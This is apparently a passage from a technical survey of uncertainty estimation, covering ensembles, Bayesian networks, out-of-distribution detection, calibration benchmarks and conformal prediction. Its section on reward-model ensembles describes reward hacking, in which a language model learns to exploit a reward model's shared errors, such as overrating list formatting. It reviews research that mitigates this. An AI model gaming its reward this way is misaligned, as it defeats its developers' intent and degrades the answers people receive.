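For values of the irreducible loss E within the estimated range, the share of reducible loss that disagreement accounts for rises as models grow, though barely at the lower end. An E of zero would reverse this trend, but it would also mean that text is perfectly predictable. In every case, disagreement accounts for less than 15% of the reducible loss. Extrapolating to a trillion weights gives central estimates of 13% to 33% for this share, depending on the model family. The exponents for disagreement itself do not depend on E.

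A second test avoided estimating E by treating a stronger model's predictions as the truth. The visible share again rose with size overall. In the largest public models, disagreement also identified the contexts with large errors better than a single model's entropy did. Disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error, compared with 10% to 27% for entropy. This test can still miss errors that the stronger model shares.

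Some public groups of models are not clean ensembles because they pair models from different generations, whose training data and methods also differ. Apart from one pair, the largest groups with separate random initializations belong to the Delphi family, and their models have at most 9.7 billion parameters.

Ensembles also became more competitive with single larger models as size grew, but most still had a higher loss than a single model with the same total number of weights or the same training computation. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' results at current sizes. According to the fitted laws, ensembles eventually have a lower loss, but the uncertainty in E shifts the crossover by a factor of more than 30 in one family and more than 500 in another.

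### Collapsing disagreement in wide networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, also found that disagreement shrinks as networks grow, and called this epistemic uncertainty collapse. Kirsch starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If separate networks' predictions have a variance of 0.04, the averages of groups of four have a variance of 0.01, so the groups agree more than the individual networks do, even without any new data. Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups and found that larger groups disagreed less with each other and were slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

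Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act as an ensemble because its layers average over many units. In small classifiers of handwritten digits, widening the layers reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed about the same. To test for a hidden ensemble, Kirsch selected ten different subsets of the weights in one wide network, and the resulting networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained ones. Kirsch acknowledges that this result is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it.

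The paper also claims, based on neural tangent kernel theory, that infinitely wide networks reach the same function from every random start. This is not true in general because, away from the data, each network keeps its random starting function, as shown in the section on wide networks. The claim is true if the starting functions are zero or negligible.

Kirsch agrees with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that larger networks disagree less, and that low disagreement is weak evidence of low uncertainty. They differ on how to interpret the decline. Kirsch treats it as a loss of information about epistemic uncertainty. This fits the digit classifiers, whose accuracy hardly changed. In the language models, error fell faster than disagreement, so disagreement captured a growing share of the error. Kirsch did not test language models or compare disagreement with the remaining error, so the results don't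 contradict each other.

### The effect of shared training

A cheaper ensemble can share part of its pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one network for part of the run, then continued it with the remaining data in different orders. If the members share a fraction s of training, the fraction of disagreement lost, compared with fully separate networks, is about

0.857 s⁰·⁴⁴⁵

Branching halfway through the run loses 63% of the disagreement, and branching with a tenth of the run left loses about 82%. The formula can't hold all the way to s = 1, because the networks are identical there and have no disagreement.

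Pairs of LoRA adapters trained from a late checkpoint disagreed a quarter to a half as much as pairs that updated all the weights from the same checkpoint, and only 9% to 18% as much as pairs of fully separate networks. Raising the adapters' rank to half the layer's width did not close the gap.

Rewarding the networks for disagreeing did not solve the problem either. In late-branching pairs, the reward made disagreement 2.3 to 2.7 times as large, but the individual networks' predictions got worse by nearly the same amount, so the ensemble's loss barely changed.

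These experiments used models of at most 170 million weights, with one pair per setting. The adapters also used a different optimiser from the full networks, which may explain part of the gap. These adapters continued pretraining, whereas most practical adapters learn a new task. The good results of Mühlematter and colleagues are compatible with these losses, because their study compared LoRA ensembles with other networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point. An adapter ensemble can improve calibration on a task and still reveal little about errors from pretraining.

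### Reward-model ensembles

Shared error matters in practice when developers train a language model to maximise a learned score. A reward model predicts which answers people would prefer, and reinforcement learning then changes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model will learn to get high scores by producing it, which is called reward hacking.

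An ensemble of reward models can catch mistakes that its members do not share. Suppose three reward models all give a good answer a score of 6, and give a flawed one 10, 7 and 2. The flawed answer has the higher average, but a rule that uses the lowest score rejects it because of the 2. If all three models overrate long answers and give a padded one 8, 8 and 7, the rule accepts it because its lowest score is 7.

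In 2023 Coste and colleagues found that using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, practically eliminated the problem when a system picked the best of many sampled answers. In their simulation, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement and also labelled the training data. The labels therefore had no systematic bias relative to the test standard, which removes one important source of shared error.

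Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. They compared ensembles whose reward models differed only in their fine-tuning with ensembles whose reward models were also pretrained separately. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and separate pretraining helped more, as the branching results would suggest. But even separately pretrained reward models made some of the same mistakes. For example, they all gave higher scores to answers formatted as lists, and the language model learned to write lists too often.

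In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one model, so that scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model. A language model trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. However, the averaged model returns only one score, so disagreement between reward models can't be used as a warning.

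## Whether uncertainty must rise away from the training data

Many researchers expect a Bayesian model to recognise unfamiliar inputs without any training on such inputs. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The functions that fit the training data agree near the data.
2. The posterior still includes functions that disagree elsewhere.
3. Their disagreement grows with distance from the data.
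4. Unfamiliar inputs are distant from the data, in the sense of distance that the model uses.

If all four are true, the functions disagree strongly on unfamiliar inputs, and high variance is a reliable warning. The same argument influences how researchers judge approximations to the posterior. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, point out that papers proposing a new approximation often test it on unfamiliar inputs, which gives the impression that the exact posterior would do well on them.

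The safest premise is that plausible functions agree near the training data. They all have to fit the training outputs, so when the noise is small they differ little at the training inputs, and smoothness extends this agreement to nearby inputs. But functions can also agree where there are no data. D'Angelo and Henning trained exact GPs to tell apart two handwritten digits, such as 0 and 1, using 1,000 images and the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network. They then searched planes through the space of images for the points with the lowest variance, where the functions agree most, and found images that barely looked like digits.

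### When the data settle the question everywhere

D'Angelo and Henning use a thought experiment to show that the posterior need not include functions that disagree away from the data. In their example, a model contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, and the data come from g. Once the data have identified g, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far from the data.

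For example, suppose the function is either g(x) = x or h(x) = x + 1, with equal prior probability, and observations have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An observation exactly on g is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under g as under h. Five such observations at inputs between 0 and 1 raise the odds to about 22,000 to 1. The standard deviation of the function's value then falls from 0.5 to 0.007, both at input 0.5 and at input one million.

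A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but a similar effect occurs whenever the data determine all the uncertain weights. In the straight-line example, extra observations at inputs 0 and 1 also reduced the standard deviation at input 5. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and the classifier became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of a point estimate. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right measure of unfamiliarity, because it would disappear with unlimited data, while unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

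That conclusion assumes that the data eventually determine every weight, which they don't always do. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the region of the training data may remain even with unlimited data from inside it. The practical advantage of Bayesian methods may still be greatest when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) used at most 5,000 training images and found that Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar images better than the corresponding scores from point estimates.

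### Kernels that do not measure distance

D'Angelo and Henning tested whether uncertainty grows with distance from the data by computing exact Gaussian process (GP) posteriors for 20 training points in two clusters on a plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With a squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation was low around the clusters and high everywhere else. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the standard deviation did not reflect where the data were, although the model fitted the training points well. Finite networks of moderate width, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), behaved like the corresponding GPs. The ReLU result is therefore caused by the prior, not by approximate inference.

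The GP variance formula explains the difference. It can be written as

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − Σ βᵢ k(x\*, xᵢ)

where the weights βᵢ are the entries of (K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*. Under a squared-exponential kernel, the first term is the same at every input, and each k(x\*, xᵢ) is a bump centred on a training input. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x\*. The comparison is loose. D'Angelo and Henning assume that no βᵢ is negative, but in the two-point example one of them is −0.35 at input 2.

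The ReLU kernel lacks both properties. Take the kernel from the section on wide networks, with one hidden layer, no biases and inputs in the plane. It can be written as

k(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

where θ is the angle between x and x′ as seen from the origin. The prior variance is ‖x‖², so it depends on the distance from the origin, wherever the data are. The correlation between two function values depends only on the angle, so it does not fade as the inputs move apart in the same direction.

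Suppose there is one observation at (2, 0), with noise variance 0.01. The squared-exponential kernel in the comparison has length scale 1 and signal variance 1.

| New input | Distance from the observation | Variance, squared-exponential | Variance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| (0, 2) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 3.60 |
| (10, 0) | 8 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The ReLU variance is lowest at the origin, where there are no data, and the most distant input has a much lower variance than an input at a right angle to the observation. Biases weaken this effect but don't remove it. With D'Angelo and Henning's settings, the prior variance of a network with one hidden layer is 1.5 + r²/4 at distance r from the origin. In their test on data arranged in two concentric rings, the squared-exponential GP was uncertain in the empty centre and between the rings, but ReLU networks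 were not.

Some other networks do measure distance. If each hidden unit applies a cosine instead of a ReLU, and A and B are the weight and bias variances, the kernel for inputs with d dimensions is

k(x, x′) = B + (A/2) [exp(−A‖x − x′‖²/2d) + exp(−A‖x + x′‖²/2d − 2B)]

The first exponential is a squared-exponential kernel with length scale √(d/A). The second is at most e⁻²ᴮ, which is 0.14 when B is 1. In the two-cluster test, this network's uncertainty looked like that of the squared-exponential GP.

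Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found a similar contrast in classification. They trained models on images of the digits 0 and 1, then tested them on weighted sums of two images, including unnatural ones such as twice the 1 minus the 0. All the methods were uncertain about an even mixture, but only the GP was uncertain about the unnatural combinations. A network sampled by HMC and one with Monte Carlo dropout were confident. Liu and colleagues conclude in the abstract that GPs always give high uncertainty on unfamiliar data. This is too general, because an infinitely wide ReLU network is also a GP. Their theorem requires small kernel values between the new input and the training inputs, and they acknowledge that a kernel that overestimates similarity will miss unfamiliar inputs.

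### Building in the return to uncertainty

Researchers have used these kernel results to design networks whose uncertainty does rise away from the training data. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, replaced the ReLU with functions that imitate Matérn kernels. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) uses periodic functions such as sines, which make the prior depend only on the difference between inputs. The predictions then return to the prior outside the data.

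The Gaussian over the weights that Kristiadi and colleagues studied limits a ReLU classifier's confidence far from the data, but the limit can still be high. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) keep the ReLU network and add variance from a GP equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units. This variance is negligible near the origin, where they assume the data lie, and grows with the cube of the distance from it, faster than the square of the mean logit.

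The earlier classifier's logit at x has mean 2x and variance x², so its approximate confidence levels off at 0.96 as x grows. If the extra GP adds a variance of x³/3, the confidence falls to 0.82 at x = 10, 0.63 at x = 100 and 0.54 at x = 1,000. The predicted class stays the same because the mean logit does not change. In all these designs, however, the rise in uncertainty comes from an assumption in the prior, and it helps only if the model's measure of distance reflects how unfamiliar an input is.

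### Unfamiliar images that are close to the data

An image's distance from the training data often doesn't reflect how unfamiliar it is. Suppose a GP compares images pixel by pixel and its only training image is a 1, drawn as a vertical line of 20 white pixels. Adding a bar of six white pixels at the top turns it into a rough 7, a digit absent from the training data. The squared distance between the 7 and the original is 6, while moving the line one column to the right gives a squared distance of 40, even though the image is still a 1. With the kernel and noise level used earlier for this image, the variance is 0.27 for the 7 and 0.87 for the shifted 1. Changing the length scale changes both variances, but the shifted 1 always has the higher one.

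D'Angelo and Henning found the same problem in real images. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were. With a short length scale, the squared-exponential GP was uncertain about familiar digits, and any length scale long enough to fix this made it confident about unfamiliar images.

The SNGP paper treats distance awareness as necessary for good uncertainty, but these digit experiments do not support that claim for pixel distance. The variance of the one-layer ReLU kernel, which does not measure distance, separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.995. The squared-exponential kernel reached between 0.893 and 0.990, depending on its length scale. The ReLU kernel may have done well because clothing fills more of the image with bright pixels, which raises the kernel's prior variance. Harder tasks might still require a more meaningful distance than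 that between pixels.

Learned features can provide such a distance, but they can suffer from feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. As a result, a detector based on feature distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

The four premises are therefore not true of Bayesian models in general, but a particular model may still detect unfamiliar inputs well. In the large HMC experiments on CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found that the sampled posterior detected both house numbers and CIFAR-100 images better than deep ensembles did. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that a high score on a detection task is not evidence that an approximation is close to the exact posterior, unless researchers know how well the exact posterior would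 do on that task.

### When the remaining disagreement harms predictions

The posterior sometimes includes functions that disagree away from the data, and this can make its predictions worse. In the same HMC experiments, the Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a point estimate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. But on the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian network's accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the point estimate.

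*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces this failure to weights that the training data leave undetermined. In the standard set of handwritten digits, pixels near the edges are black, with value 0, in every image. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels always multiply zero, so they never affect the likelihood. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for each of these weights equals its prior, however many images there are. Training a point estimate with weight decay instead pushes these weights to zero.

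Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training and each of their weights into one hidden unit has a prior variance of 1. If a corruption raises all of these pixels to 0.3, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3 to the unit's input. If the rest of the input is 1, a ReLU outputs 1 under the point estimate but 1.76 when averaged over the posterior. Every affected unit passes a similar error to the next layer.

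The problem also arises when two pixels are equal in every training image, because the data then constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues prove that it arises for any linear relation between input features that holds in every training input. A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image, so black edges need not cause the problem there, but linear relations within the small patches it processes do.

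Noise is especially harmful because it breaks these relations. When the team added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training digits varied least, the Bayesian network lost accuracy but the point estimate did not. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were similarly robust. Bayesian networks did fairly well on rotated and stretched digits, which tend to preserve the relations. With fog or changed brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

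Ensembles largely avoid the problem because they average point estimates, each trained with weight decay. GP regression avoids it because its mean is also its most probable function, so directions that the data don't determine raise the variance without shifting the prediction.

The proposed remedy is a prior called EmpCov, which gives the first-layer weights of each unit the covariance matrix

αΣ + εI

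where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. A pixel that never varies then has a weight variance of only ε. If ε is 0.0001, the random amount in the example has a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 3, and the unit's average output stays at 1.00. EmpCov made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in most tests, especially on noisy images and on images from a different source. It did not solve the problem completely. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian network was still less accurate than a point estimate, and a convolutional network for digits needed a further change to its prior.

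In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) keep a point estimate of the weights and multiply each hidden unit by a random variable. This noise acts like a range of corruptions during training. Increasing its spread made the networks' probabilities more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

### Generalising or staying uncertain

EmpCov improves predictions by removing disagreement. In the example, it leaves the network's output almost unaffected by a change in 100 pixels that were constant in training. But a user could have used that disagreement to recognize that the image was unusual.

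D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation and high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs can conflict more broadly. They fitted two GPs to 35 noisy points sampled from about two periods of a sine wave. The GP with a periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for the one with a squared-exponential kernel, though both figures varied considerably between repetitions. The periodic kernel also gave a higher marginal likelihood. But it treats inputs a whole number of periods apart as the same input, so the GP's predictive variance is as low a thousand periods away as it is among the data.

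This confidence is justified if the function really is periodic everywhere. If the pattern changes outside the observed range, the GP's predictions there will be wrong despite their low uncertainty, and the 35 points are not enough to tell which case holds. Henning writes in the 2026 introduction that the model's assumption determines the answer where data are rare. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their example of an irrelevant input with an extreme value. Whether uncertainty should rise therefore depends on which changes matter for the task.

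Training a network to be uncertain can have a similar drawback. Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to assign every class equal probability on them. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most unknown classes but reduced accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. They also note that convolutional networks are designed to give the same prediction when an object moves, so their predictions are poor at revealing such movement.

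Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, prove a version of this trade-off. For a classifier with K classes, let L be the average cross-entropy between an even distribution and its predictions on unknown classes. Its lowest possible value is log K, when every prediction is even. The loss on shifted images of known classes is then at least

C − √2 √(L − log K) − 2d

where C is a constant and d measures how differently classifiers of the given type can behave on the two kinds of image. Making the classifier less certain about unknown classes lowers L and raises this minimum loss. If d is large, the bound says little, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it is limited in practice because some unknown objects closely resemble known ones.

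They also argue that the conflict is avoidable, because the theorem concerns class probabilities and a model can express more than one kind of uncertainty. Their method trains separate uncertainties for unknown classes and for shifted images of known ones. In their tests, it detected unknown classes better than earlier methods without losing accuracy on shifted images. It still needs outliers during training. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of such outliers depends on how closely they resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later.

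Another reply, suggested in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is to redefine the task as detecting inputs to which a model cannot, or should not, generalise. Under this definition, a tumour classifier that works equally well on slides from a new hospital would not need to flag them. Its users could still choose to reject every slide that differs from the training data if they considered a wrong diagnosis serious enough.

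## How the estimates perform on shifted and unfamiliar data

Researchers have to measure how reliable a model's confidence is outside its training data, because theory does not establish this. A method whose uncertainty estimates are reliable on corrupted images may still give poor estimates on images from classes the model wasn't trained on.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran one of the first large comparisons of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, newsgroup posts and records of online ad clicks, then tested them on increasingly altered data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 kinds of corruption at five severity levels, producing 80 altered versions of each test set.

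Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the alterations to the test sets became more severe. The table gives the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across the altered test sets. The ensemble had ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.164 |
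| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.109 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 0.069 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.123 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.053 |

Dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but the ensemble was clearly better at the upper quartile, where its ECE on ImageNet was less than half that of any other method. There are no ImageNet figures for variational inference because it was too difficult to train on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process did no better than the other last-layer methods.

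The ensemble's lead did not come simply from having more weights. Doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network improved neither its accuracy nor its calibration on images with medium or heavy corruption. In Abe and colleagues' tests, a single wider network did match an ensemble, but on new photographs rather than corrupted ones.

Temperature scaling fails under shift because it applies one correction to every input. Suppose the gap between a two-class network's logits is typically 4 on familiar images. This gives a confidence of 0.98, but the network is right only 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and corrects the confidence to 0.88. On blurred images, the gap shrinks to 3 and accuracy falls to 60%. The same temperature now gives a confidence of 0.82. Lowering it to 0.60 would take a temperature of about 7.4, which cannot be estimated from the familiar images.

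Other methods sometimes did better than ensembles. On rotated and shifted digits, variational inference gave the best probabilities, although it was the least accurate method on ordinary digits. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in the advertising data by replacing categories at random. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once they replaced more than 60% of the values. Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the advertising data, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

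Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In a further test, classifiers learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA and then received a mixture that included 60 classes absent from their training data. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Six methods on data with known probabilities

Because real datasets don't include the true probability of each label, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated their own data from known distributions in *Calibrated and uncertain?*. Each point had two coordinates and belonged to one of two overlapping classes, whose proportions depended only on the distance from the origin. They trained the models on between 250 and 10,000 points, nearly all within a few dozen units of the origin, then tested them at distances of 80 to 120 units and 700 to 1,000 units.

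Four of the six methods used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a loss designed to make its members disagree, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were a GP classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates the density of each class.

All six were reasonably well calibrated where training data were plentiful. Far from the data, the ReLU networks usually gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 with an estimated uncertainty near zero. Some settings gave less extreme predictions, but those networks were also worse on familiar data. Replacing the ReLU with tanh, whose output is bounded, sometimes made uncertainty rise away from the data, though not consistently across datasets or training sizes.

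The GP gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty at both distances, regardless of the amount of training data. The mixture model was also uncertain, but its probabilities drifted away from 0.5 as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors.

A predicted probability near 0.5 indicates a lack of evidence, but the true probability may be far from 0.5. In one of the two main datasets, the true probability moves closer to 0 or 1 in the sparse outer region of the test data. The networks' extrapolation happened to match this trend, so their estimates there were better calibrated than the GP's, which were closer to 0.5.

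The GP also failed on a third dataset, where both classes had the same distribution. The correct probability was 0.5 everywhere, so a constant hidden function fits the data perfectly. As the dataset grew, the fitted signal variance approached zero, and so did the GP's uncertainty, even far from any training point. Marginal likelihood fails similarly on constant data, as described in the section on how a GP computes its variance. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from these simple two-dimensional datasets.

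### What pretraining has changed

Networks trained from scratch on small datasets still lose calibration under shift. In the 2026 tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, a single network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.034 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 0.323 at the highest level of corruption, where its accuracy was 56%.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new places. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. In a separate test, the improvement appeared to come from the pretraining and not the size of the models.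 Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further, and ensembles of pretrained networks were the best calibrated overall.

Roschewitz and colleagues also improved the calibration of single networks on shifted data by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out data used for recalibration. Adding about a tenth as many photographs as there were held-out images worked well, even for medical images. However, this often worsened calibration on familiar data, and in ensembles it often worsened calibration on shifted data too.

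Recalibrating a pretrained network on familiar data alone can do harm. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, tested a vision transformer on ImageNet and on the same images at the highest level of corruption:

| Method | ECE, ordinary images | ECE, corrupted images | NLL, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.058 | 0.028 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 3.27 |
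| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 3.28 |

This probably happened because the transformer was underconfident on ordinary images, as Hekler and colleagues found for other recent classifiers. Temperature scaling would then have raised its confidence on every image, including corrupted ones where its original confidence had been about right.

TrustMix measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. As this distance grows, it gives less weight to the network's logits and more to a fixed fallback distribution. It uses familiar validation images to learn how quickly the weights should change with distance. These images vary enough in distance to show where the network becomes less reliable. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the most distant validation images, results on shifted data were usually much worse than when they removed the same number at random.

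TrustMix had low ECE on corrupted images, but its NLL was slightly higher than the uncorrected network's, so its forecasts were no more informative. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, it reduced ECE under the heaviest corruption from 0.288 to 0.192, which is still a large error.

### Methods compared on ImageNet

*Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images for many methods on one architecture, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The AUROC for detection is averaged over several sets of images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

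| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.844 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.3% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.837 |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.5% | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.843 |
| LoRA ensemble | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.842 |
| MIMO | 80.6% | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.836 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.833 |
| Hydra ensemble | 80.9% | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.863 |
| Deep ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.855 |

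MIMO trains one network to process several inputs at once and uses its separate outputs as ensemble members. A packed ensemble divides one network into smaller independent ones. Hydra, which the paper introduces, makes three copies of a trained transformer and removes different attention heads from each copy. Attention heads combine information from different places in the image. Hydra then fine-tunes the copies and merges them into one model.

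The single pretrained network was already well calibrated on familiar images, so the other methods had little to correct. The deep ensemble was the most accurate and had the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL). Most of the methods that need less compute than the ensemble did no better than one network at detecting unknown classes.

Hydra had the best AUROC when its attention heads were chosen using validation data meant to test uncertainty. Without such data, its AUROC was 0.854, about the same as the deep ensemble's.

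Averages like these combine results for distant and similar classes, which differ widely. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) used the same architecture and followed OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images. In OpenOOD, "far" test sets contain images that differ clearly from the training classes, such as close-ups of textures, while "near" sets show similar kinds of object. A single network had an AUROC of 0.908 on the far sets and 0.780 on the near ones. A deep ensemble raised these only to 0.921 and 0.788.

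Detectors built on models that connect images with text also do worse on near sets than on far ones. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.967 on textures, a far set, but 0.842 on NINCO, a near set.

Similar comparisons for Bayesian methods on large pretrained models are rarer. Gabetni and colleagues tested a Laplace approximation on the last layers of a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The approximation reduced average ECE across nine datasets from 8.7% to 6.0%, while temperature scaling reduced it to 4.0%. The Laplace approximation also raised the AUROC for detecting classes outside ImageNet from 0.708 to 0.718.

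### How the comparison affects the ranking

The ranking of methods depends on whether researchers recalibrate them first. In 2020 Ashukha and colleagues argued that comparing NLLs is misleading unless each method gets its own best temperature, because the temperature alone can otherwise determine the ranking. They also measured each method by the number of separately trained networks needed to match its performance. On familiar images, only a few networks were needed to match many elaborate methods.

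Averaging the predictions of calibrated networks can make the ensemble underconfident. Suppose three networks each have 80% confidence on every two-class question, are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. All three agree on 52% of questions, with an average confidence of 80%. On the other 48%, two outvote one, and the average confidence in the majority answer is 60%. The ensemble's mean confidence is therefore about 70%, but its accuracy is about 90%. Real networks share many mistakes, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

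Rahaman and Thiery showed in 2021 that an ensemble is not necessarily better calibrated than its members, and recommended recalibrating after averaging. Lafage and colleagues found an example on ImageNet, where a single transformer had an ECE of 0.01 and the ensemble had 0.03 until temperature scaling reduced it to 0.01. When they scaled both, the ensemble's lead in detecting near out-of-distribution classes shrank from 0.8 to 0.3 percentage points of AUROC.

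Roschewitz and colleagues found that recalibrating after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data, but scaling each member before averaging was better under shift. The example of the three networks suggests that scaling first helps under shift because averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar data, which partly offsets the overconfidence that shift produces.

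A deep ensemble of three transformers takes almost three times as long to run as one, while Hydra took only 1.07 times as long in the low-precision arithmetic that Gabetni and colleagues used. MIMO and packed ensembles also need little more computation than one network, but in the table they were less accurate and worse at detection.

The computing time needed to add uncertainty estimates to a trained network varies even more. The method in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with AUROCs of 0.931 and 0.953 on two networks and took about three seconds to run on the test data. Some of the strongest alternatives took hundreds of seconds or more.

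How well a method performs on corrupted images often doesn't predict how well it performs on new classes. In the 2019 benchmark, temperature scaling was poorly calibrated on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images but gave the highest entropy on images of house numbers. The Bayesian network in the large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments also did poorly on corrupted images but well on new classes. In Gabetni and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble was the most accurate method, but MIMO had a higher AUROC (0.881, compared with 0.861 for the ensemble).

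Small differences in AUROC can also come from the implementation. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reran six OpenOOD detectors on the same network. One detector scored 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points below its published result because it estimated its reference values from training images instead of validation images. This difference is larger than the deep ensemble's 1.1-point lead over a single network in the ImageNet table.

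### Conformal prediction

A nominal 90% interval may contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports that 90% intervals from ensembles of five networks contained the true value between 34% and 84% of the time. The networks were trained on squared error and did not predict a noise variance, which may explain part of the shortfall.

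Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the width of such intervals, and works with any model. Suppose a house valuation model makes these errors on nine held-out sales, in thousands and in order of size:

2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 21

For 80% coverage, the method uses the eighth smallest error, 15,000. If the model predicts a value of 300,000 for a new house, the interval runs from 285,000 to 315,000.

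The 80% coverage follows from ranking the new house's unknown error together with the nine known ones. If the new house is no different in kind from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most 15. With n held-out examples, the method uses the error whose rank is (n + 1) times the desired coverage, rounded up.

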